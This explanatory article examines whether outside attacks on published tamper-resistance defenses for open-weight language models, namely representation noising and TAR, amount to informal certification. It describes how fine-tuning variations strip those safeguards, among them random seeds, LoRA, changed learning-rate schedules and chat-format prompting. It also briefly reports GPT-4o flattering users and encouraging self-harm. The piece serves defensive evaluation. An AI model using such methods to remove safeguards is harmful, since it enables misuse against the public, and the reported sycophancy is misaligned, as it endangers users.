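# Can independent attacks on published tamper-resistance defenses serve as informal certification?

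## Open-weight models, removable safeguards and the question of who checks them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. The term is narrower than "open source", because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training software. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as capable examples, all from Chinese developers. It also cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

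Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers inspect it directly, and lets a hospital or security team run it on its own machines without sending data elsewhere. It also lets users remove the developer's safeguards against misuse. Several research groups have published methods meant to make removal harder, and other groups have published the results of attacking those methods. No organization certifies these methods, so people deciding whether a model is fit for release have little evidence beyond the developer's claims and the public record of attacks.

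### How safeguards get in and how they come out

A safeguard is a property that developers train into a model to limit misuse, most commonly refusal of harmful requests. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. At each step, the software runs a small batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. In refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and a further phase often rewards the answers that human raters prefer.

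Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. One common method trains the model so that hazardous text, such as text on biological weapons, produces something close to random noise in its internal layers, while its handling of other text stays the same. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested two defenses that build on this idea, representation noising and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied that approach.

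Refusal safeguards installed by fine-tuning can also be removed by fine-tuning, at low cost, by a user who has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several results from the research literature. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In another, fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples, or even on harmless data, was enough to weaken a model's refusals, so a user can damage a safeguard without intending to. Jain and colleagues' 2023 explanation, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, and a little more fine-tuning on a suitable task brings them back.

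Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activations that could weaken its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form, and others include pruning (deleting selected parts of the network) and merging the weights of several models. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes. No known method makes removal impossible. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defense can at most make removal laborious. They doubt that current defenses do even that. An attacker may need only minutes of work and tens of dollars to remove safeguards that withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, though finding suitable training data could be a further obstacle.

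### What a developer gives up on release

A company that keeps its weights private can guard against misuse on its own servers. Filters can block dangerous requests and answers, staff can watch for patterns of abuse, and the company can check identities and close accounts. Once a user runs the model on other hardware, the company sees none of the requests. It can publish its filters alongside the weights, but they are separate programs that the user can switch off. The Chinese developer DeepSeek takes this into account in a December 2026 policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will remove its server-side protections when it tests any model it plans to publish.

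Closed models can also be tampered with. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their private models, and researchers have used these services to remove safeguards, including those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from this that limits on publishing weights miss the real weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. Open and closed models do share this vulnerability, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, refuse a customer or shut the service down. It can do none of these things once other people have downloaded the weights.

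Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If evaluators had then found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

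Most users have neither the ability nor the wish to remove a safeguard, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a skilled team can do it once and pass copies of the altered model to people who could never have done the work. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already in circulation. A safeguard therefore gives limited protection if it stops the average user but not the best-equipped one. Qi and colleagues similarly distinguish an average-case safety problem, in which ordinary users may damage safeguards by accident, from a worst-case security problem, in which the developer has to stop every adversary. Tamper-resistance research mostly concerns the security problem, and the developer has to gather all its evidence about it before release.

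### What certification involves

Engineers face a related problem when a product must resist deliberate attack, and certification is one established answer. A certification scheme has a named certifier responsible for the judgment, a stated standard, a test against that standard, a certificate that buyers can ask to see, and a way to withdraw the certificate if the product turns out to be faulty.

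Qi and colleagues use safe ratings as an example of a precise security claim. A TL-15 rating from Underwriters Laboratories, the American testing organization, means that a safe can resist an expert for 15 minutes if the expert uses only the common burglary tools on a fixed list. The terms make clear that the rating does not cover a burglar who has an hour or a tool that is not on the list. Security researchers call such a statement of what the attacker knows, has and may do a threat model. Qi and colleagues want researchers who publish defenses for open-weight models to be equally strict, by either testing against every change an attacker might make to the weights or stating which changes their claim covers and testing those thoroughly.

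The comparison with safes has limits. Fifteen minutes is a sensible figure for a safe because a burglar's risk of discovery grows with time. Nobody interrupts a person altering a downloaded model at home, and an attacker who fails loses only the computing used and can start again from the original file. A threat model for weights therefore has to count something other than time under pressure, such as fine-tuning steps, computing cost or the data an attacker would need. Safe owners also want their safes to hold and can replace one that loses its rating, whereas some people who download a model want its safeguard to fail, and news of a lapsed certificate would help them. Withdrawing a certificate ordinarily protects the public from a bad product, but here it would mostly protect future releases that rely on the same defense.

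Informal certification means trusting a defense because of its public record under attack, without any body issuing a certificate. A research group publishes a defense and states what it can withstand. Others then try to break it, often with adaptive attacks, which they design for that defense using knowledge of how it works. They break it if they demonstrate that it fails under conditions it was claimed to withstand. If skilled attackers try and none succeed, confidence in the defense grows.

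Independent attacks on published defenses provide loose versions of two of the five parts of certification, the standard and the test. The standard is the published claim, which the defenders wrote themselves. The test is the outside attacks, though nobody decides how many there should be or how hard the attackers should try. There is no certifier or certificate, so each reader has to find the relevant papers and judge them. There is also no formal withdrawal. A published break may persuade everyone who reads it, but no rule requires a developer who relied on the defense to notice or act.

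### Who would judge the evidence

How much these gaps matter depends on how people want to use the record. Some proposals would make evidence about tampering part of a release gate, a condition developers must meet before publishing weights. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call tests of a model's worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and they want third-party audits for models stronger than the closed frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) asks developers to invest in safeguards that still work after others have modified the model. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that American laboratories release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule once they pass independent risk evaluations. The case for gates is not settled.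 In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them.

A developer can try to pass such a gate in two ways. It can remove the safeguards and show that the resulting model is still not dangerous enough to matter, or it can show that the safeguards are hard to remove. Only the second way requires a claim of tamper resistance, and that claim becomes more tempting as models grow more capable and the first way stops working.

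Either way, someone has to assess the evidence, and so far there has been little of it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten much-downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests under tampering, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. They add that developers may have done work they did not report. When a developer does run tests, its own staff may be the only judges. DeepSeek's policy, for example, gives the decision on its more capable open-weight releases to an internal ethics committee, and according to ChinaTechNews the company does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses.

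Independent testing matters because defenders' own results have tended to look better than what other teams find. Casper and colleagues observe that papers introducing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples, while the best defenses tested by other teams have withstood only several hundred training steps. The size of the gap is hard to judge from these numbers alone because one step may use dozens of examples. A certifier would have had to choose a single unit before testing began.

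### Two ways of measuring a safeguard

Researchers measure the effect of an attack on refusal by putting a fixed set of harmful requests to the altered model and counting how many it fulfills. The share is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests asked

A model that fulfills 90 of 300 harmful requests has an attack success rate of 30 percent. A second model trained to recognize harmful answers usually judges the responses, and some test sets use a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes or no. The result depends heavily on the requests and the grader. Qi and colleagues ran an unattacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two test sets and got harmful answers to about 22 percent of the requests in SORRY-Bench and about 4 percent in HEx-PHI. An attack success rate therefore means little without the test set and the same model's rate before the attack.

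Researchers usually test knowledge removal with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that guesses scores about 25 percent, so a developer who has removed the hazardous knowledge hopes for a score near that. An attacker then fine-tunes the model and tests it again. If a model scored 70 percent before the removal, 25 percent after it and 65 percent after the attack, the attacker has recovered nearly everything the developer took out. A final score of 30 percent would mean the defense had held against that attack.

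A WMDP score near 25 percent can mean that a model lacks knowledge about weapons or that it can no longer answer questions at all. Researchers therefore run tests of general ability alongside WMDP, to see whether the defense has ruined the model for ordinary work. WMDP is also a proxy, since picking the right option from a list is different from helping a person carry out an attack. Qi and colleagues found that WMDP accuracy does not always reflect whether a model has lost the knowledge in question.

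## What two published defenses claimed

A safe's TL-15 rating is useful because it specifies the burglar's tools and the time allowed. Similarly, a claim that a model "resists tampering" can be tested only if the research group specifies the model, the kinds of tampering, the attacker's budget, the measure of harm, and how much the defense reduces the model's usefulness.

The first blank needs a specific entry because a defense that works in one network may fail in another, and because outsiders download and attack a particular checkpoint (one saved version of a model's weights). The kinds of tampering determine which attacks count against the claim. The budget corresponds to the safe's 15 minutes. The measure of harm needs both a test and a score that counts as failure. The last blank rules out trivial solutions such as overwriting the weights with random numbers, which would prevent misuse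 but make the model useless.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense meant to stop fine-tuning from making a chat model answer harmful questions. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, which is meant mainly to keep knowledge about weapons out of a model. Qi and colleagues later chose to re-evaluate both defenses because each team had defined a threat model and described conditions under which its defense failed. Both original papers already contained considerable evidence against a broad reading of their claims.

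### How representation noising works

Refusal training leaves harmful capabilities in place, so Rosati and colleagues tried to remove the information an attacker would build on. They worked on the model's representations, the lists of numbers each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating the harmful information underneath.

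The defense is a round of extra training before release. Like all such training, it lowers a loss, a number that measures error. Here the loss has three terms:

loss = stability + α × noise − β × ascent

Stability is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. The harmless text includes refusals, because the method requires both a harmful and a safe answer to every harmful question. Ascent is the prediction error on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this error, which makes the model worse at producing such answers. Noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and training reduces that distance. The constants α and β weight the noise and ascent terms.

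Gradient ascent without the noise term mostly changes the last few layers. The earlier layers still encode harmful text in detail, and a short attack can reconnect them to the output. Rosati and colleagues therefore apply both terms at every layer. They exclude the words of the question so the model can still read a harmful question and refuse it.

The case for noise comes from information theory. Let X be a harmful text and Z its representation inside the model. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much someone who saw only Z would learn about X, and it is zero if Z looks the same whatever X was. The noise term rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If N is the noise distribution, a textbook identity splits the average divergence into two parts:

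average KL(p(Z|X) ‖ N) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(Z) ‖ N)

Neither part can be negative, so driving the left side to zero also drives I(X;Z) to zero. The model computes its output from Z, so the output cannot contain information about X that Z lacks. An output with no information about the harmful text cannot be a useful answer to it.

This reasoning holds for one fixed set of weights, but an attacker changes the weights. After some fine-tuning, the early layers may produce informative representations again. Rosati and colleagues address this with a theorem about the probability that training will move the model from the released weights to harmful ones, and they argue that lower mutual information at the start reduces that probability. Their proof uses a simplified version of an earlier formula, which omits the randomness of real training and a gradient divergence term that they concede might play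 a major role. In practice, the noise term is also only estimated from samples, and training reduces it but not to zero.

Their experiments support one part of the explanation better than the other. The defense does need to change the network's early layers. When the team froze the first ten layers while installing it, the attacked model was as harmful as one with no defense, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. The evidence that information disappears is weaker. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a layer's representations and predicts whether the text was harmful. The probe's accuracy fell clearly on an early version of the defended model. On a version with the setting used for the main results, which resisted attacks better, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, a probe tests only whether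 harmful text is recognizable, and a model might recognize a harmful answer without being able to write one.

### The claim for representation noising

Rosati and colleagues tested their defense mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with seven billion weights. They repeated the main test on a larger Llama model and four Qwen models, after searching for new training settings for each. The attack was fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, with one pass through 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight adjustment. The 10,000-example attack took 26 minutes on rented hardware and cost less than two dollars.

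A classifier scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the team averaged the scores over 300 test questions. The questions came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers that also supplied the training data. The undefended model averaged 0.05 before any attack and between 0.47 and 0.74 afterward. The defended model also averaged 0.05 before any attack, but only between 0.08 and 0.13 afterward.

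Qi and colleagues restate this as a claim that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. The restatement is easier to grasp than an average score, but the two are not equivalent. An average of 0.12 could mean that 12 answers in 100 were plainly harmful, or that all 100 were slightly suspect. Garbled text also scores low, so a low score need not mean a refusal. Rosati and colleagues mark several of their lowest scores as broken output, and report that near-zero scores on the other models often came from a model that stopped producing coherent text during the attack. An attacker who breaks a model this way can still try a gentler attack, which may succeed.

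The reported loss of usefulness was small. Accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects) fell from 46 to 45 percent, and the defended model learned five harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one. A larger loss appears in an appendix, where the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered in full fell from 88 to 71 percent.

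The paper reports several limits that narrow its claim considerably. In the main test, the defense had trained on the same examples that the attack used, which the team calls the best case for a defender. The defense still resisted attacks using whole categories of harm, such as violence, that the team had withheld from its training. It failed when the attack data came from another source. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from a different set of harmful questions raised the score to 0.74, while the same number from BeaverTails left it at 0.06. Rosati and colleagues add that defenders are unlikely to have data that closely resembles the attacker's.

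More forceful attacks also worked. With 10,000 examples and a higher learning rate than in the main test, the score again reached 0.74, and a second pass through the data sometimes succeeded. The results also depended on the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Under the strongest attack in the main test, the seed the team used for its headline results gave a score of 0.11, while two others gave 0.75 and 0.77. A different appendix gives a more favorable account of one of those two seeds. The team did not report averages across seeds because the results varied so much between them, and wrote in a footnote that the method "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence."

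The abstract of "Representation Noising" describes a defense "that operates even when attackers have access to the weights." The paper's more specific claim, mainly about checkpoints of Llama-2-7B-Chat, is that the average harmfulness score stays at or below 0.13 after one pass of fine-tuning at moderate learning rates, on up to 10,000 examples similar to those used to train the defense. It also claims little loss of general ability. An outsider could test these claims, but they would not reassure a developer much, because an attacker can use different data, train longer or raise the learning rate.

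### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues compared their own defense, TAR, with other defenses, including representation noising. They fine-tuned a model defended with representation noising on harmful conversations from a source that Rosati and colleagues, who invented the method, had not used. The model's attack success rate, averaged over five attacks, rose from 18.8 to 74.5 percent, which fits the weakness on unfamiliar data that Rosati and colleagues had reported. TAR instead trains the model against simulated attacks.

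It begins with an ordinary safeguard that need not be tamper-resistant. For weapons knowledge this is random mapping, which resembles representation noising. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Random mapping assigns each token of hazardous text a random vector r and trains the model so that the token's representation h points along it:

loss = average of (1 − |cos(h, r)|) over hazardous text + prediction error on text to retain

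The first term shrinks as h lines up with r, because the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A fixed rule always assigns the same r to the same token. The representations therefore stop reflecting what a passage means but still differ from token to token, which is closer to scrambling than to erasure.

Random mapping alone brought the model's score on the biosecurity part of WMDP down to 27 percent, close to chance. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 59 percent on average, most of the way back to the undefended model's 70.5 percent.

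The second stage, which the team calls tamper-resistance training, uses meta-learning, a way of training a model that takes into account how it will respond to later training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but Tamirisa and colleagues looked for weights from which hazardous tasks are hard to learn.

Each round has an inner loop nested in an outer loop. In the inner loop, the software starts from the current weights θ and fine-tunes them on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The result is a set of attacked weights, attack(θ). In the outer loop, it tests the attacked weights on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on, calculates what adjustment would make them perform worse, and applies that adjustment to the original θ. It then discards the attacked weights and simulates a new attack. The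 team ran 750 rounds for each weapons domain. The objective is:

minimize λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is averaged over the simulated attacks and is low when the attacked model performs badly on hazardous text. L_retain applies to the model before any attack. It adds the prediction error on ordinary text to a penalty for representations that drift from those the model had at the start of this stage. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Calculating exactly how a change to θ would carry through 64 steps of fine-tuning takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the adjustment calculated at the attacked weights directly to θ.

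The choice of L_TR took some trial and error. An obvious option is to push the attacker's prediction error as high as possible. When the team tried it, the error shot up in the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell, so an attacker only had to keep going. They switched to maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability p over the possible next tokens:

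entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is highest when the model gives all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, which makes its prediction uninformative. L_TR is negative entropy. With L_TR, the simulated attacker's error eventually stayed high along the whole 64-step path. The team also plotted longer attacks on defended models. The plateau extended past 64 steps, and it lasted longer when training had used longer simulated attacks. A defense trained against 64 steps could therefore be expected to resist somewhat longer attacks, though how much longer would have to be tested.

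### The claim for TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that their defense resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, though they later narrowed the claim. They tested it against 28 adversaries, each a fixed fine-tuning recipe with its own choice of data, step count and training options, and ran all 28 themselves.

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also from Meta, with separate defended versions for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Only fine-tuning attacks were in scope, not attacks through cleverly worded prompts. Under the threat model, the attacker can use any amount of computing short of a significant fraction of what it took to train the original model, on the reasoning that someone with more could train a model without safeguards. The test budgets were far below that limit but larger than those in the representation noising tests. A 1,000-step attack on TAR used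 tens of thousands of examples, and a 5,000-step attack used several hundred thousand.

WMDP accuracy was the measure of harm. In biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5 percent, while the defended model scored 24 percent before the attacks and an average of 31.3 percent after them. The attacks therefore recovered about 6 of the 45 points between guessing and the undefended model's score. In the other two domains, the undefended model scored only 48 and 46 percent, so there was less knowledge to remove and a low score after an attack is less impressive.

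TAR reduced the model's usefulness more than representation noising did. On MMLU, excluding subjects related to biosecurity, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 54.9 percent, a loss of more than a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. With λ_TR at a quarter of its final value, accuracy would have been 62.5 percent, but the average score after attack would have been 40.8. The defended model could still learn harmless material. Fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 56.7 to 64.2 percent and left its WMDP score at 24.

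The team also built a version of TAR for refusals, with weaker results. After attack, the defended model fulfilled 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Before any attack, it fulfilled 31.4 percent, more than the ordinary model's 14.7 percent.

The authors warn that tamper resistance requires more resources from an adversary at first but "can eventually be circumvented." They also report that the safeguard worked unevenly against forms of fine-tuning that take less compute.

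### Twenty-eight adversaries and one average

The figure of 28 suggests a broad search. The list of biosecurity adversaries is narrower than that:

| What the adversary did | Number | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned all the weights on one collection of biology text that TAR trains the model to forget | 18 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on the same collection with LoRA | 2 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on hazardous biology text that TAR's training never used | 2 | 1,000 |
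| Fine-tuned on the same unused text for longer | 2 | 5,000 |
| Fine-tuned on text that TAR trains the model to retain | 2 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on a sequence of text to forget and text to retain | 2 | 1,000 |

Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 adversaries were variants of one approach on one dataset. They differed in training options such as the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments) and the number of examples per step. Only two ran for the 5,000 steps in the headline claim. For chemical security and cybersecurity, the team had no comparable unused text and tested 24 adversaries, none for more than 1,000 steps.

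LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. It takes much less memory than training all the weights, so many people who customize models on modest hardware use it. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR team's own results already showed that LoRA largely broke the safeguard. This may be partly because none of the simulated attacks in TAR's training used LoRA.

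The main results nevertheless gave one average over all the adversaries. A simplified case with invented scores shows how that can mislead. Suppose 26 adversaries leave a defended model at 27 percent on WMDP, and the two that use LoRA bring it to 65 percent. The average is

(26 × 27 + 2 × 65) ÷ 28 ≈ 29.7 percent

which looks close to guessing, although anyone who uses LoRA gets a model at 65 percent. If the team now adds 28 more variants of the attacks that fail, the average drops to 28.4 percent. The defense appears to have improved, but the model is the same and LoRA works as well as before. If the team instead counts each of the table's six rows once, the average rises to 33.3 percent. The highest score is 65 percent in all three versions.

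The published average is similarly ambiguous. A mean of 31.3 percent over 28 adversaries could result from three of them recovering the full 70.5 percent while the other 25 averaged 26.6, or from every adversary making slight progress. In the first case, anyone who finds one of the three successful recipes can recover the full 70.5 percent, while in the second, the model resisted everything the team tried.

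If the adversaries were a random sample of what people do to downloaded models, their average result would estimate how well a typical attempt goes, which bears on the average-case safety problem. Qi and colleagues note that even then the calculation should allow for near-duplicates in the list. For the worst-case problem, they argue that evaluations should stress the most successful attack, since a determined attacker can try several recipes and keep the best. Tamirisa and colleagues printed each adversary's result in a grid next to the average, so a careful reader could find the weak spots, but they gave these little weight in their summary figures and claim of resistance.

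TAR's claim also covered LoRA, since the threat model included fine-tuning by an attacker with limited computing power and the team had listed LoRA as an adversary. On a strict reading, the paper that introduced TAR also reported a break of it.

The defenders' choice of tests affected the average in another way. An earlier version of TAR fell to the adversary that combined text to forget with text to retain, which brought its WMDP score to 63.9 percent. The team added a short simulation of that attack to TAR's training, and the score after the full-length attack dropped to 24.7 percent. The average over all 28 adversaries fell from 50.2 to 31.3. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch a specific weakness once they know about it, and the results support this. But it also means that some of the 28 were attacks the team had already trained against. The team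 had also chosen many of the others during early experiments, when they could still adjust the method in response to the results.

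## How independent researchers overturned the claims

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google published a re-examination of representation noising and TAR. Both defenses failed, in some cases under attacks that the defenders had already run and reported as unsuccessful. The team usually changed one detail of a test at a time, and most of the results took about as much computing as the original tests. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted both this paper and the TAR paper for 2025.

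### The terms of the re-examination

Qi and colleagues attacked the checkpoints that the two teams had released, so a failure could not have come from a mistake in rebuilding the defenses. Both teams had also published their code, which let the researchers start by reproducing the original numbers. The researchers consulted both teams to confirm that their implementation was correct, and they switched to a newer TAR checkpoint at the TAR team's request.

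They also kept their attacks inside each defense's threat model. They attacked representation noising only by fine-tuning, mostly at the learning rates Rosati and colleagues had used in their main test, and did not count results at the higher rates where Rosati and colleagues had already reported failure. Their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, a fifth of the maximum that Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed it could resist. They tested TAR only for biosecurity, the one domain in which the TAR team had released a defended checkpoint of this model. They left out the refusal version because the TAR team had reported only a marginal gain.

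### The same attack, five times

Training software usually shuffles the examples, but Rosati and colleagues had turned this off in their code and had the model always choose its most likely next token, so every repeat of a test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published numbers with these settings, then turned shuffling on, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times.

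The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but the range was wide. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models scored almost the same as an attacked model with no defense. Rosati and colleagues had reported similar variation in an appendix, but the five runs showed it in their main test, on the checkpoint they had released.

The team did the same with three of the 28 adversaries from the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely, leaving the model near 25 percent on the biosecurity part of WMDP, and that one partly succeeded, raising it to about 45 percent. When the team ran each adversary five times, the best run exceeded 60 percent for all three, close to the undefended model's 70. The published figures again lay within the range of these runs, so the TAR team had accurately reported one outcome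 of attacks whose results varied widely between runs.

A software fault had hidden this variation from Tamirisa and colleagues. In the updated version of their paper, they explain that a widely used data-loading library had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default seed. The test attacks therefore went through the hazardous text in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training. After correcting the fault, the team saw the variation too.

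Zhang's (2025) graduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, supports the finding. Zhang attacked TAR both by training all the weights and by parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. The same attack succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. TAR resisted tampering better than models without safeguards, but Zhang considered the inconsistency a critical risk because an attacker needs only one success to release a harmful model.

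### How many runs a defender needs

Suppose an attack removes a safeguard in 30 percent of runs. A defender who tries it once has a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail. The chance that five independent runs all fail is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

so even a defender who runs it five times will miss the weakness about one time in six. An attacker who makes five attempts has an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and can test each result and keep the best.

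The calculation also works in reverse. If an attack has failed in every one of *n* runs, its true success rate *p* may still be well above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Chance of this if the attack works 30% of the time | Highest plausible success rate |
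|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 59 | almost 0 | just under 5% |
| 299 | almost 0 | just under 1% |

Five runs in which an attack fails are consistent with an attack that works nearly half the time. It takes 59 such runs to put the success rate below 5 percent. That number applies to a single attack with fixed settings, so the same assurance against each of 28 adversaries would take 1,652 runs. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and the TAR team's runs were not.

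A defense that lets only 5 percent of attacks succeed would still offer little protection if attempts are cheap, because an attacker would need 20 attempts on average. The most expensive attack in the main test of representation noising cost less than $2, so 20 attempts would cost less than $40. Repeated runs let a developer estimate how likely an attack is to work, but estimating what the safeguard costs an attacker also requires the price of each attempt.

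Five runs were enough for the re-examination, because one success disproves a claim that an attack does not work. They give only a rough estimate of how often it works, since one success in five is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent. Qi and colleagues recommend that defenders repeat attacks with different seeds and report the worst result, because defenders cannot control which seeds an attacker will use. They do not set a minimum number of runs.

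### The same attack in other software

Two fine-tuning programs can use the same data, learning rate and number of steps and still differ in how they calculate the model's error or group examples. Both defending teams had written their own training programs for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a standard program that many users have refined over several years.

With the standard program, attacks on representation noising became more successful and more consistent, and the defended model ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR were also generally more successful and consistent with the standard program. An attacker would probably use it, since it is free and well documented and nobody outside the defending team has a reason to prefer the team's own.

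Qi and colleagues found a flaw in the code for representation noising that likely helped make the defense look stronger than it was. Training software pads the shorter texts in a batch with meaningless filler so that all have the same length, and it should ignore this padding when it measures the model's error. The code of Rosati and colleagues included the padding and the text of the question in that measurement, so the simulated attack partly trained the model to predict filler.

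The data also had problems. About 75 percent of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Some questions in BeaverTails appear several times with different answers and conflicting safety labels, and the original team used individual labels when a majority vote would have been sounder. These faults could have distorted the results in either direction. Qi and colleagues kept the original data in their main comparison so that only the software differed. They then repeated the test with 699 new questions and up to 4,986 new attack examples, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defense's training data. Again, the defended and undefended models did not differ significantly.

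### Why TAR appeared to work

The original TAR evaluation used 28 adversaries, which varied in learning rate, optimizer and other options. Qi and colleagues took one of these attacks and changed only its schedule, meaning how the learning rate changes during a run, to one that none of the 28 had used. The original attack gave erratic results and sometimes failed, while the altered one consistently recovered most of the model's WMDP score with the same amount of computing.

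The researchers plotted the model's prediction error during attacks that TAR seemed to resist, and saw it shoot up in the first few steps. The gradients, which determine how far each step moves the weights, were extremely large at that point. The researchers suspect that these oversized adjustments broke the model, which would explain why it scored near chance afterward. They therefore chose a schedule that would keep early training stable. The spike largely disappeared, and the error fell smoothly toward zero.

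A defense can therefore look strong on WMDP without protecting much, because the attacker may have ruined the model by accident. Consistent with this, Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's scores on other subjects were low too. They consider this acceptable because it is up to the attacker to keep the altered model useful. That is reasonable if attackers cannot avoid the damage, but the altered schedule let them avoid it. The TAR team acknowledges that legitimate users may also end up with a poor model if their training data happens to include some of the material TAR targets.

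The TAR team chose entropy as its training objective to avoid a defense that worked only in the first few steps. But in the longer attacks that Qi and colleagues plotted, the finished model still depended on what happened at the start. They concluded cautiously that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on the instability" of early training. This explanation is still useful because it gives future testers a specific weakness to check, one that a longer list of random variations could easily miss.

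Qi and colleagues also repeated one of the TAR team's two LoRA attacks, and it again largely removed the safeguard.

### The same questions in another format

An evaluation can also mislead when nobody attacks the model. In the standard version of WMDP, the software checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most probable, rather than asking for a written answer. The first TAR checkpoint scored 24 percent this way, about what random guessing would get.

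Qi and colleagues then wrapped the same questions in the chat format that Meta designed for the model, which uses markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends. The model usually replied in sentences instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers extract the chosen option from the full reply. The model's accuracy rose above 45 percent. Adding only the marker that normally opens a text, and keeping the standard scoring, raised accuracy from 24.0 to 39.8 percent.

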